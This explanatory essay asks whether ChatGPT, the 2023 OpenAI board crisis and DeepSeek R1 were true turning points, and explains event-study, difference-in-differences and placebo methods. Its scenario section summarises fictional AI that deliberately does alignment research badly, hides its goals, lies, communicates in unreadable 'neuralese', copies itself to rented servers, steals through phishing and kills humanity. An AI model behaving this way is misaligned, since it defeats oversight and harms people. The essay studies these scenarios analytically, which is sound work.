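# Whether ChatGPT, the OpenAI board crisis and DeepSeek R1 were the turning points that AI scenarios lead us to expect

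## What AI scenarios mean by a turning point

An AI scenario is a story-like account, with dates, of how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years and how companies, governments and the public might respond. Researchers and think tanks write scenarios to work through details that a general forecast leaves vague. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance.

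Many scenarios have a single-event plot, in which pressure builds for some years and then one event or decision settles how the story ends. Readers who take such stories seriously will watch for the event, and commentators have announced its arrival at least three times: when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then reinstated him, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025.

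Enough time has passed to ask whether the announcements were right. A turning point is an event that causes a lasting change of direction that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without it. An event's fame doesn't show whether it was a turning point, since even a very famous event can leave the direction unchanged.

### Three events and what people said about them

ChatGPT lets anyone hold a typed conversation with a large language model. This is a neural network, in effect a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Its developer first trains it on much of the internet to predict the next piece of text, then trains it further to follow instructions. OpenAI offered ChatGPT free on the web, and a million people signed up within five days. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, wrote on Twitter on 3 December 2022: "ChatGPT is scary good. We are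 not far from dangerously strong AI."

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in November 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Under this unusual arrangement, the board answered to OpenAI's stated mission rather than to shareholders, so it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, even if investors objected. The board fired him on 17 November. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board. A New York Times column by Kevin Roose was headlined "A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now".

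DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained, largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It is also an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published the trained parameters and anyone may download and run them. US export controls restrict which advanced chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China. R1 startled Washington because many American officials had expected those controls to keep Chinese developers well behind. A week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. By then, the investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

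These verdicts came within days, and they concern different things. Musk was talking about how close dangerous AI was, Roose about who would control it, and Andreessen about rivalry between two countries. An event might be a turning point in one of these and leave the others unchanged, so we can't judge whether it was a turning point without specifying in what respect.

### One choice and two endings in AI 2027

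*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. AI that does AI research drives the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure its effect with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which covers better training methods but not buying more chips. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain, with AI help, makes a week and a half of ordinary progress in one week. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. A system called Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027, it reaches 10 by June, and Agent-4 raises it to about 50 in September, which is close to a year of ordinary progress every week.

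Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that the goals it has acquired differ from the ones its developers wrote down. *AI 2027* attributes this to OpenBrain's training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions it cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest, so it reinforces whatever scores well.

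The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect and falls short of proof. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks (research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals). Noise should make them worse, but the improvement would make sense if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that research badly. Probes of its internal activity also show it processing ideas about deception and takeover when its assignments give it no reason to. In October 2027 a whistleblower passes an internal memo to The New York Times, the government steps in, and a joint committee has to choose between continuing with Agent-4 and slowing down, with DeepCent only two months behind.

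In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, the successor wins officials' trust, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies, shut the system down and start again with models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but according to Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027*, power becomes concentrated among those who own or control the AI.

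The two endings have much in common. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and around April 2028 in the slowdown ending. Both endings include robot factories in special economic zones and a treaty between the United States and China that a jointly designed AI enforces. The choice made in October 2027 shifts the arrival of superintelligence by about four months, but it mainly affects whether the resulting systems serve any human being.

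Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, then went back to the fork and wrote a more hopeful branch. They did not begin by searching for the one decisive moment, and they say they explored many other branches along the way. A footnote to *AI 2027* calls it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case the committee would have had nothing to decide. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text for general readers, puts the turning point earlier than the fork. He hopes that real researchers will remember the adoption of "neuralese", an internal code that lets AI systems think and communicate without readable English, as "the decision that doomed humanity" in the story. OpenBrain takes that step in March 2027, seven months before the committee's choice.

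The exact months also deserve some caution. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to be true but gives people something definite to examine. The team tried to make the scenario as plausible as that level of detail allowed.

### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios, each with a shared opening and two endings.

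| Scenario | Where the endings part | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Mid-2027: one last enormous training run disappoints, or it succeeds | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | Early 2027: the US bars open release of the largest models, or goes further and claims authority over cloud providers abroad | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | From early 2029: research on controlling AI catches up with its abilities, or falls behind | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
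| Arms race | Mid-2028: China invades Taiwan, or blockades it | Hot war; Multipolar world |
| Take-off | From early 2030: the AI systems that run the economy broadly serve human welfare, or have only appeared to | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

A scenario can have two endings without a single event deciding between them. In Arms race, one event does decide, because a decision in Beijing leads to either a shooting war or a tense peace. In Plateau, the ending depends on the result of one training run. The endings of Diplomacy diverge gradually over a couple of years of research. In Take-off, no event separates the endings. They depend on whether the AI systems share human goals, which is already settled by 2030, although the people in the story cannot tell.

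The clearest turning point in the set comes in Diplomacy, before the scenario splits into two endings. In September 2027 a company releases Nova, a personal AI agent, and Diplomacy calls the public reaction a new "ChatGPT moment", which shows that the real event had already become a template. Soon afterwards the company discloses that Nova, told by a user to make fast money from cryptocurrency, has copied itself to rented servers and taken about $140,000, mostly through phishing and theft from digital wallets. The company and the US military's cyber command soon shut the copies down. The damage is trivial by the standards of AI scenarios, but within weeks AI safety heads the diplomatic agenda and a summit in Washington agrees to pool money for research.

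In CFG's story, a different company had published evidence a year earlier that one of its models nearly escaped in much the same way. Specialists were alarmed, but policymakers paid little attention. The story suggests that governments acted only after a public incident, even though the information was already available. That is a strong claim about how politics works, and real events can provide evidence for or against it.

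CFG's method helps to explain why its scenarios tend to change abruptly. Its staff reduced the future of AI to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. That lead can shrink gradually, but the answer changes only when the lead falls below a year. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the staff removed those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. Where stories overlapped, CFG used the same text "until a distinctive event happened". It assigned no likelihoods to the results. After the releases from DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Alibaba, the staff updated the ending of Take-off so that capable developers are spread across more countries.

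Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has moved somewhat away from the plot of *AI 2027*. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind, so a pause by one company would achieve less. The group's later *AI 2040: Plan A* does open with a single large step, a verified deal between the United States and China, but the deal slows AI development. Larsen, in Axios' *First look* (2026), spoke of careful interventions over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

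### Four tests

In a single-event plot, the event happens at a definite time, the outcome depends on it, its effects last, and those effects come mainly from the event rather than from everything else going on. We can test a real event against each of these four conditions.

1. Timing: the change starts with the event and not before it. If Chinese developers had been catching up all through 2024, a narrow gap in February 2025 does not date from the release of R1.
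2. Dependence: without the event the change would not have come, or would have come much later. If a rival was about to release a chatbot as good as ChatGPT, OpenAI's release brought the boom forward by a few months and no more.
3. Persistence: the change lasts. A share price that collapses on a Monday and recovers by the summer has not changed direction.
4. Concentration: the effects fall mostly within a short time after the event, and people can trace them to it. A law that passes two years after the OpenAI board crisis, for which its drafters had a dozen other reasons, counts for little here.

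Effects that pass the concentration test are concentrated consequences. Diffuse consequences are spread over years and across many actors, and the event is only one of their many causes. They can be larger in total than concentrated ones, but they make a poor ending for a story and are hard to attribute to a particular date.

The tests can disagree. A product launch may have a precise date and permanent effects, yet still fail the dependence test because three other companies had nearly finished the same product. Dependence is also the hardest to check because it requires knowing what would have happened without the event. We have no such alternative branch for the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023. Scenario writers can write one, but readers may not believe it. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending the only realistic path of the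 two. If that is right, the choice in October 2027 was never really open.

Dependence is also a matter of degree, and how much delay counts as "much later" varies with the question. In *AI 2027*, a two-month lead is enough to make stopping look reckless, so an event that brought AI forward by half a year would matter a great deal in that scenario. It would matter very little in a study of how office work changed over a decade.

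## How to measure whether an event changed a trend

Researchers measure an event's effect by estimating what would have happened without it and subtracting that estimate from what did happen. Three common methods differ in how they make the estimate. An event study predicts a share's return from its past relation to the market. Difference-in-differences uses the change in a comparison group that the event did not affect, and a test for a trend break extends the series' own earlier trend.

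### Event studies

Economists use event studies to measure what a piece of news did to the value of a firm. The method, as MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes it, relies on rational investors, whose trading moves prices as soon as news arrives. If that holds, a few days of prices are enough to capture effects on profits that will take years to arrive. The steps are:

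1. Pick the event date and a short event window, such as the day of the event and the day after.
2. Take a long run of ordinary trading days before the event and fit a straight line that relates the share's daily return to the return of the whole market. The intercept, alpha, is the share's usual return on a day when the market stands still. The slope, beta, is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%.
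3. On each day of the event window, subtract the return that the line predicts from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over the window and compare the sum with the share's usual noise.

In symbols, for share $i$ on day $t$, with $R_{mt}$ as the market's return:

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\hat{\alpha}_i + \hat{\beta}_i R_{mt}), \qquad CAR_i = \sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2} AR_{it}$$

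Suppose alpha is 0.05%, beta is 1.5, and the market falls 2% on a day when the share falls 10%. The line predicts a fall of 2.95%, so the abnormal return is −7.05%. If the share's abnormal returns typically vary by 2% a day, this is 3.5 times the usual variation and very unlikely to be chance. But noise grows with the square root of the number of days, so over 25 days the usual variation is 10%, and the same abnormal return would not stand out.

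Short windows are more precise, but they miss slow reactions. R1 came out on a US market holiday, and Nvidia's shares fell sharply only a week later, on 27 January. A two-day window that starts on the first trading day after the release misses the fall, while extending the window by four trading days includes it. Moving the event date to 27 January would invalidate the usual significance test, which assumes that the analyst chose the date without looking at the returns. The only reason to choose that date is that prices fell on it, and anyone who picks the day with the largest fall will find a large abnormal return.

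Anticipation causes the opposite problem. If traders expect a release, the price moves beforehand, and a window that opens on release day shows little change. The best dates are those on which uncertainty ends. For example, people knew the date of the 2024 US presidential election years in advance, but not who would win. To study how the election changed people's conversations with chatbots, *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used the moment when the Associated Press called the race.

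Confounding events are harder to deal with. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash the next day, so any window longer than a day mixes the effects of both releases.

### Difference-in-differences

Most things that an event might change have no share price. To study questions on a forum or code that programmers publish, researchers often compare a group that the event could affect (T) with one that it could not (C):

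$$\hat{\delta} = (\bar{Y}_{T,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{T,\text{before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{C,\text{after}} - \bar{Y}_{C,\text{before}})$$

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, applied this method to more than 13 million Trustpilot reviews. For short periods around OpenAI's price cuts and new models, they compared unverified reviews, which cheap AI text could affect, with reviews that Trustpilot had linked to a confirmed transaction or experience. Subtracting the change in one group from the change in the other removes the effect of anything that changes both equally, such as a holiday. Lerman and colleagues worry little about a day or two of advance warning because people who fake reviews, unlike stock traders, have no obvious reason to change their behaviour before the better or cheaper model is available.

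Countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT at first can also serve as the comparison group. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) compares programming activity in countries with and without access. The paper uses quarterly data and counts the whole fourth quarter of 2022 as "after" the launch, although ChatGPT was available for only the last 32 of its 92 days. This would make any real effect in that quarter look smaller. The paper also tries a variant called synthetic control, which replaces the plain average of the comparison countries with a weighted one. The weights are non-negative, add up to one, and are chosen so that the weighted average follows the countries with access as closely as possible before the launch.

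That variant exists because difference-in-differences makes the strong assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. In an invented example where this assumption fails, the number of monthly posts on an advice forum falls by two each month for reasons unrelated to AI, while a gardening forum on the same site stays at 80 posts a month. A chatbot launches at the start of month 13.

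| Months | Advice forum, posts per month | Average | Gardening forum, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 124, 122, 120, 118, 116, 114 | 119 | 80 |
| 7–12 | 112, 110, 108, 106, 104, 102 | 107 | 80 |
| 13–18, after the launch | 100, 98, 96, 94, 92, 90 | 95 | 80 |

The launch had no effect, but a naive comparison of the six months before it with the six months after shows a fall from 107 to 95 posts, or 11%. The midpoints of the two periods are six months apart, so a steady decline of two posts a month accounts for the whole difference. Subtracting the change in the gardening forum doesn't correct the error, because that forum stayed at 80 and (95 − 107) − (80 − 80) is still −12. Adding more forums with the same two trends would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

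### Trend breaks at a known or unknown date

A regression that includes the earlier trend gets the invented example right. Let $D_t$ be 0 before the event date $T$ and 1 from then on:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the earlier trend, $\beta_2$ is a jump in level at the event and $\beta_3$ is a change in slope. For the advice forum $\beta_1$ is −2 and the other two are zero, so there is no trend break. With real, noisy data, the analyst fits the line once without a break and once with one, and checks whether the break reduces the errors by more than chance would. With $SSR_0$ and $SSR_1$ as the sums of squared errors without and with the break, $q$ as the number of coefficients that may change, $k$ as the number in the full model and $n$ as the number of observations:

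$$F = \frac{(SSR_0 - SSR_1)/q}{SSR_1/(n-k)}$$

This is the Chow test, and it requires a date chosen in advance. When the date is unknown, the analyst computes $F$ at every date except those near the ends of the series and takes the largest value, and the date that produces it is the estimated break. The largest of many values tends to be high even in a series with no break, so the threshold must be higher. In a long series, for a break in one coefficient, the usual 5% threshold is about 3.8 at a single preset date and about 8.7 for a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the data. Someone who tests November 2022 because they saw a bend in a graph near that date has already searched by eye, so the lower threshold is too lenient.

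*Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. It tracks 47 weeks of visits from ChatGPT to web pages whose owner had reworked them to appear in chatbots' answers. In the last four weeks, the pages' relative share of these visits was 4.85 times its average before the change. But the share had already been growing by 2.7% a week, and a regression that includes this trend estimates a jump of only 1.82 times and no significant change in slope. The jump has a p-value of 0.001, meaning that random variation of the kind the model assumes would produce one that large about once in a thousand cases. However, when the same regression was run at every candidate date before the change, it estimated jumps of up to about 1.9 times, even though the owner had done nothing. Judged against those jumps, the p-value is 0.16, which most researchers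 would not count as evidence of an effect.

### Placebo dates

A useful check on all three methods is to run the analysis at placebo dates, when nothing happened. The name comes from the dummy pills in drug trials. In the invented example, a pretend launch at month 7 gives 107 − 119 = −12. The real launch gives the same result, so the check exposes the mistake.

In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), Ibrahim and Zaki compared several kinds of Reddit community with 90 hobby communities, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Posts to communities for casual curiosity, such as those where people ask for simple explanations, fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002). But when Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the analysis with 66 earlier dates in place of the launch date, they also found an average fall of about 18%. The small p-value made chance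 an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it couldn't rule out a decline that began before ChatGPT.

Ibrahim and Zaki compared December 2021 to May 2022 with the same months a year later, which removes seasonal swings and limits how far communities can drift apart. But the later period covers only ChatGPT's first six months, when many people had yet to try it. A second comparison extends to 2024 and 2025, by which time Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and begun to put AI-written answers above its search results. They do not attribute the changes in that longer window to ChatGPT.

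With enough placebo dates, an analyst can calculate a p-value directly. If $k$ of $N$ placebo estimates are at least as large as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + N}$$

*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), on a policy of the Chinese social network Weibo, uses 19 placebo dates, so the lowest p-value it could get is 1 in 20, or 0.05. More dates help only if they are fairly independent. Ibrahim and Zaki use 66 windows that share most of their months with their neighbours, so they do not treat the spread of the 66 results as a margin of error.

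Placebo results can also be easy to misread. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 6.9 million posts and comments in Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with speeches in Congress. They then compared the change after 30 November 2022 with the change after the same date in 2021, and found that comments became more polarized after ChatGPT's release. To rule out other causes, they ran placebo tests that moved the launch date to three earlier points.

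| Date treated as the launch | Shift among liberal-leaning authors | Shift among conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 (actual) | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| One year earlier | +0.0033 | −0.0030 |
| Six months earlier | +0.0036 | −0.0020 |
| 8 November 2022 (midterm elections) | −0.0009 | −0.0004 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that Reddit was not already polarizing, and a steady earlier trend does look unlikely. But the placebo estimates should be close to zero, and two of the three pairs are about as large as the real pair, with the signs reversed. Because the method finds shifts of 0.003 at dates when nothing launched, we have little reason to believe the shift of 0.003 it finds at the actual launch.

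The way the study labels commenters may explain the reversed signs. Wang and colleagues classed people as liberal or conservative from their comments between 1 June and 1 December 2021. Some people will have been labelled because of a few unusually partisan comments that autumn, and their later comments would tend to be more moderate, an effect known as regression to the mean. This would affect the comparison year, because the labelling period ends almost exactly at that year's cutoff. It would not affect the winter of ChatGPT's release, because the comments on both sides of that cutoff were written well after the labelling period. Subtracting the comparison year's drift towards the centre would therefore make commenters appear to move away from the centre when ChatGPT was released, with a sharp break at the cutoff.

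The numbers fit this explanation. The regression for the date one year earlier implies that liberal-leaning authors moved by about +0.0030 after 30 November 2021. If they did not move after 30 November 2022, the method would give −0.003, which is the published result. Labelling authors from an earlier period and rerunning the analysis would show whether any effect remains.

*Let Time Tell* (2026), on the statistics of such before-and-after designs, points out that placebo tests can refute the assumed counterfactual but cannot confirm it. They can't detect a confounding event that happened at the same time as the real one. They are still informative when a trend was already changing but changed more at the real date than at the placebo dates. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tests for changes of slope in features of scientific writing, such as the use of em dashes.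 Placebo breaks in January of each year from 2018 to 2021 often give changes in the same direction as November 2022, but November 2022 gives the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons. So the drift began before November 2022 and probably sped up around that time.

### How much of an AI stock return came in release weeks

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, provide an unusually direct measure of concentration. They obtained records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records cover 380 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text) from January 2024 to April 2026. Borri and colleagues combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one index of AI use. For each US-listed firm they then estimated an "AI beta", the extent to which its shares move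 with that index after allowing for the market, over the latest 13 weeks:

$$r_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \beta_i^{AI} AI_t + \beta_i^{m} r_{m,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Firms with high AI betas are often not technology companies. Retail has the highest average of any industry, and the average for high technology is close to zero. Each week, Borri and colleagues sorted firms into five groups by AI beta and calculated the return from buying the top group and betting against the bottom one. Over 108 weeks from March 2024 to March 2026, this earned 0.604% a week. That return is statistically significant, but it falls to 0.293% when every firm counts equally instead of by market value, and to 0.350% when the AI betas also allow for movements in semiconductor shares.

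They then ran an event study around 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From release day to the fifth trading day after it, firms with high AI betas outperformed those with low ones by 1.7% on average. Adjusting for the market alone reduced this to 1.2%. Adjusting for five standard factors and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning) reduced it to 0.9%, which was weakly significant. With the same adjustment, there was no significant effect over a two-day window. Another 36 releases, mostly from smaller developers, had weaker effects.

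When Borri and colleagues dropped every week with one of the major releases, the strategy still earned 34.3 basis points a week. It is tempting to divide 34.3 by 60.4 and say that 57% of the return came outside release weeks, but those are averages per week, and there are far more ordinary weeks than release weeks. The share depends on how many there are of each. Some releases fell in the same week, and the release calendar works out at about 26 release weeks, which leaves 82 others. Adding up weekly returns without compounding gives:

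| | Weeks | Average per week | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 108 | 60.4 basis points | 65.2 percentage points | 100% |
| Without a major release | 82 | 34.3 basis points | 28.1 percentage points | 43% |
| With a major release | 26 | about 143 basis points | 37.1 percentage points | 57% |

About 43% of the return therefore fell outside release weeks. An error of two weeks in the count would change this share by only about one percentage point. The other 57% came in release weeks, which were roughly a quarter of all weeks. The return was substantially concentrated in those weeks, but a few announcements were far from accounting for all of it.

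The strategy would presumably have earned part of that 57% without the releases. At the ordinary rate of 34.3 basis points, it would have earned 8.9 of the 37.1 percentage points in those weeks anyway. But returns began to drift upwards before releases and levelled off only about five trading days after them, so some of the effect fell in neighbouring weeks that count as ordinary. Borri and colleagues also caution that their study covers an early, fast-moving phase of AI, and that OpenRouter's customers probably include a larger share of developers and expert users than the general public does.

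In their data, growth in AI use is less concentrated than the returns. Weekly token use on OpenRouter rose from 11.4 billion to 15.6 trillion, and no single release accounts for the increase.

### Expectations and the missing counterfactual

Share prices reflect what investors expect firms to earn. An important event may barely move them if investors already expected it, and a mistaken panic can move them a lot. They also leave out anything that doesn't affect profits. If a boardroom decision made an AI disaster slightly more likely, or shifted power from a nonprofit to its investors, a stock chart would not show how large that change was.

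These methods cannot test dependence either, but for a different reason. An event study compares share returns with what they would have been on the same trading day without the news. Suppose that another company would have released a chatbot as good as ChatGPT four months later. The abnormal return on 30 November 2022 might have been just as large, because investors would still have learned that day what such a product could do. Comparing countries does not solve this, because programmers in a country without ChatGPT still lived in a world where it existed, and companies there could copy it. The comparison measures the effect of access to ChatGPT, whereas the dependence test concerns a world in which OpenAI never released it.

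To judge whether later developments depended on an event, we need evidence of what the people involved were already doing and would probably have done next, such as which products rival companies had nearly finished and which laws officials had drafted. Data about what happened after the event cannot show what would have happened without it.

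## The release of ChatGPT and its effects on use, markets and work

ChatGPT gave the public a new way to use a kind of model that OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI (2022) announced it as a free research preview, built on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI had trained that model further using the same method as for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow written instructions using people's rankings of its answers. The main difference was that OpenAI added conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts, and mixed these with its older examples.

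Before ChatGPT's release, programmers could already pay to use similar models through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software call a model. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the same basic models had been available there for almost a year. His colleague John Schulman added that ChatGPT differed little from those models in raw ability on standard benchmarks but was easier to use.

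ChatGPT was also not the first chatbot of its kind. Google had built two, Meena and LaMDA, and had let small numbers of people try LaMDA since August 2022. Meta put BlenderBot 3 online the same month, and the startup Character.AI opened its role-playing chatbots to everyone in September. ChatGPT was more useful than these for ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing code, and anyone in a supported country could use it free in a web browser. *Decoding ChatGPT's Success* (Gomes and Okano-Heijmans, 2024) calls it the first widely accessible general-purpose chatbot.

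### How many people used it

The most quoted early figure, 100 million users in two months, is an estimate that the bank UBS based on web-traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb (Hu, 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Reuters). The December figure in ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) also comes from UBS. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) cites a weekly user count that OpenAI gave in November 2023.

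Later user figures come mostly from OpenAI. Its *How people are using ChatGPT* gives one for mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* uses press reports to cover the period before that. For 2026, AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives the February figure, and *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays the November figure.

| Date | Users | Kind of figure | Reported by |
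|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 57 million | UBS estimate | ITIF |
| January 2023 | 100 million a month | UBS estimate | Hu |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week | OpenAI's count | Kreitmeir and Raschky |
| December 2024 | 350 million | Press reports | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2025 | 700 million a week | OpenAI's count | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | 900 million a week | OpenAI's count | AFP |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion a week | OpenAI's count | IT之家 |

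After a year, ChatGPT had about a twelfth of the weekly users it has now. Use seems to have levelled off in the spring of 2023, more than tripled during 2024 and grown more slowly in late 2025. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The billion "active users" it announced in July 2026 were counted across all its products, including the programming tool Codex.

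Even so, few technologies have spread this fast. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the time that consumer technologies such as the telephone and the microwave took to reach American homes. Extended to 2022, the trend implies that a new technology would take about eight years to reach 10% of homes. ChatGPT reached 10% of Americans as weekly users in just under two years. The comparison is loose because it compares individuals with households and because the starting date is debatable. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020 would add two years, but ChatGPT would still be well ahead of the trend.

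### Firms whose workers do exposed tasks

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, asked whether investors expected the new technology to help firms that employ many office workers. They took 19,265 tasks from a US government database of occupations and had a language model judge which ones ChatGPT could help people do more effectively. They used these judgements to calculate each occupation's exposure, then each listed firm's exposure based on its employees' jobs. They sorted the firms into five groups by exposure and compared the most exposed group with the least exposed from 30 November to 14 December 2022.

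The most exposed group earned 0.44 percentage points more per day, or almost 5 percentage points over the 11 trading days. The gap did not close afterwards. It remained when Eisfeldt and colleagues compared firms only within the same industry and when they left out technology firms, so it was not simply a rally in companies that sell AI.

Eisfeldt and colleagues chose the two-week window based on how much attention ChatGPT got on Twitter. That is better than choosing it based on share prices, but the window contains other major news. On the day of the launch, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, signalled slower increases in interest rates, and American shares rose by about 3%. Inflation figures followed on 13 December and a rate decision on 14 December. The study adjusts for the market and for standard risk factors, so this news could explain the gap only if it favoured exposed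 firms over otherwise similar ones. Such an effect seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, but one two-week episode is too little evidence to rule that out.

They also looked at hiring up to August 2023. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another had 8% fewer job postings and 0.6% lower hourly wages after the release. The fall in postings is harder to attribute to ChatGPT because American technology companies, which employ many people in exposed occupations, had hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022 and then cut back as interest rates rose.

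Borri and colleagues found that the share prices of firms with high AI betas also rose around later releases. But the two studies' measures of exposure are nearly unrelated. When Borri and colleagues worked out which occupations the market associates with growing AI use, existing measures of occupational exposure explained less than 2% of the variation. Investors may have changed their minds about who benefits, or at least one of the measures may capture something other than exposure.

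### Stack Overflow and freelance work

The evidence from the programming forum Stack Overflow is cleaner. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared weekly posts there with those on four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two covered advanced mathematics, which ChatGPT then handled poorly. The comparison allowed each site its own linear trend, so that a steady decline would not be counted as an effect of ChatGPT.

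Posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% relative to the comparison sites. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 5% to 25%, and the uncertainty is probably wider because Stack Overflow was the only treated site. The decline began about eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch and reached around 25% by late April 2023. Votes on posts did not change, so people were not just taking their worst questions elsewhere.

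ChatGPT probably made Stack Overflow's existing decline much steeper. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 when ChatGPT launched, or by some 7,000 a year. In the next six months they fell to 40,000, a drop that would have taken almost three years at the old rate (the paper that reports these figures puts it at more than five, but its figures don't support that). By 2025 the forum received only a small fraction of the questions it had in 2022.

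Freelancers did not all fare alike. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, followed workers on a large online platform from May 2022 to October 2023. After ChatGPT's release, translators got less work and earned less, while web developers got more work and earned more. To explain the difference, Qiao and colleagues used a Cournot model, in which competing sellers each decide how much to offer. In the textbook version, with $n$ identical freelancers, each one's profit is

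$$\pi = \frac{(a-c)^2}{b(n+1)^2}$$

where $a$ is the highest price any client would pay, $c$ is the freelancer's cost of doing a job, and $b$ is how quickly the price falls as freelancers offer more work. AI lowers $c$, because freelancers work faster with it. It also lowers $a$, because clients can do more for themselves. Freelancers benefit as long as $c$ falls faster than $a$, and lose from each further improvement once $a$ falls faster. Qiao and colleagues call the level of AI performance at which this changes the inflection point, and it differs by occupation.

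They tested the idea on eleven more kinds of freelance work and on a second release, GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. Some kinds of work gained from both releases, some lost from both, and some gained from ChatGPT but lost from GPT-4. As the model predicts, none lost from ChatGPT and then gained from GPT-4. Two releases less than four months apart are a weak test, particularly as OpenAI at first offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers. But if the model is even roughly right, no single release was the turning point for all kinds of work, since translators had passed their inflection point by the end of 2022 and web developers had not.

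### Italy's ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the block late that month. This let researchers observe what happened when a country lost access to ChatGPT.

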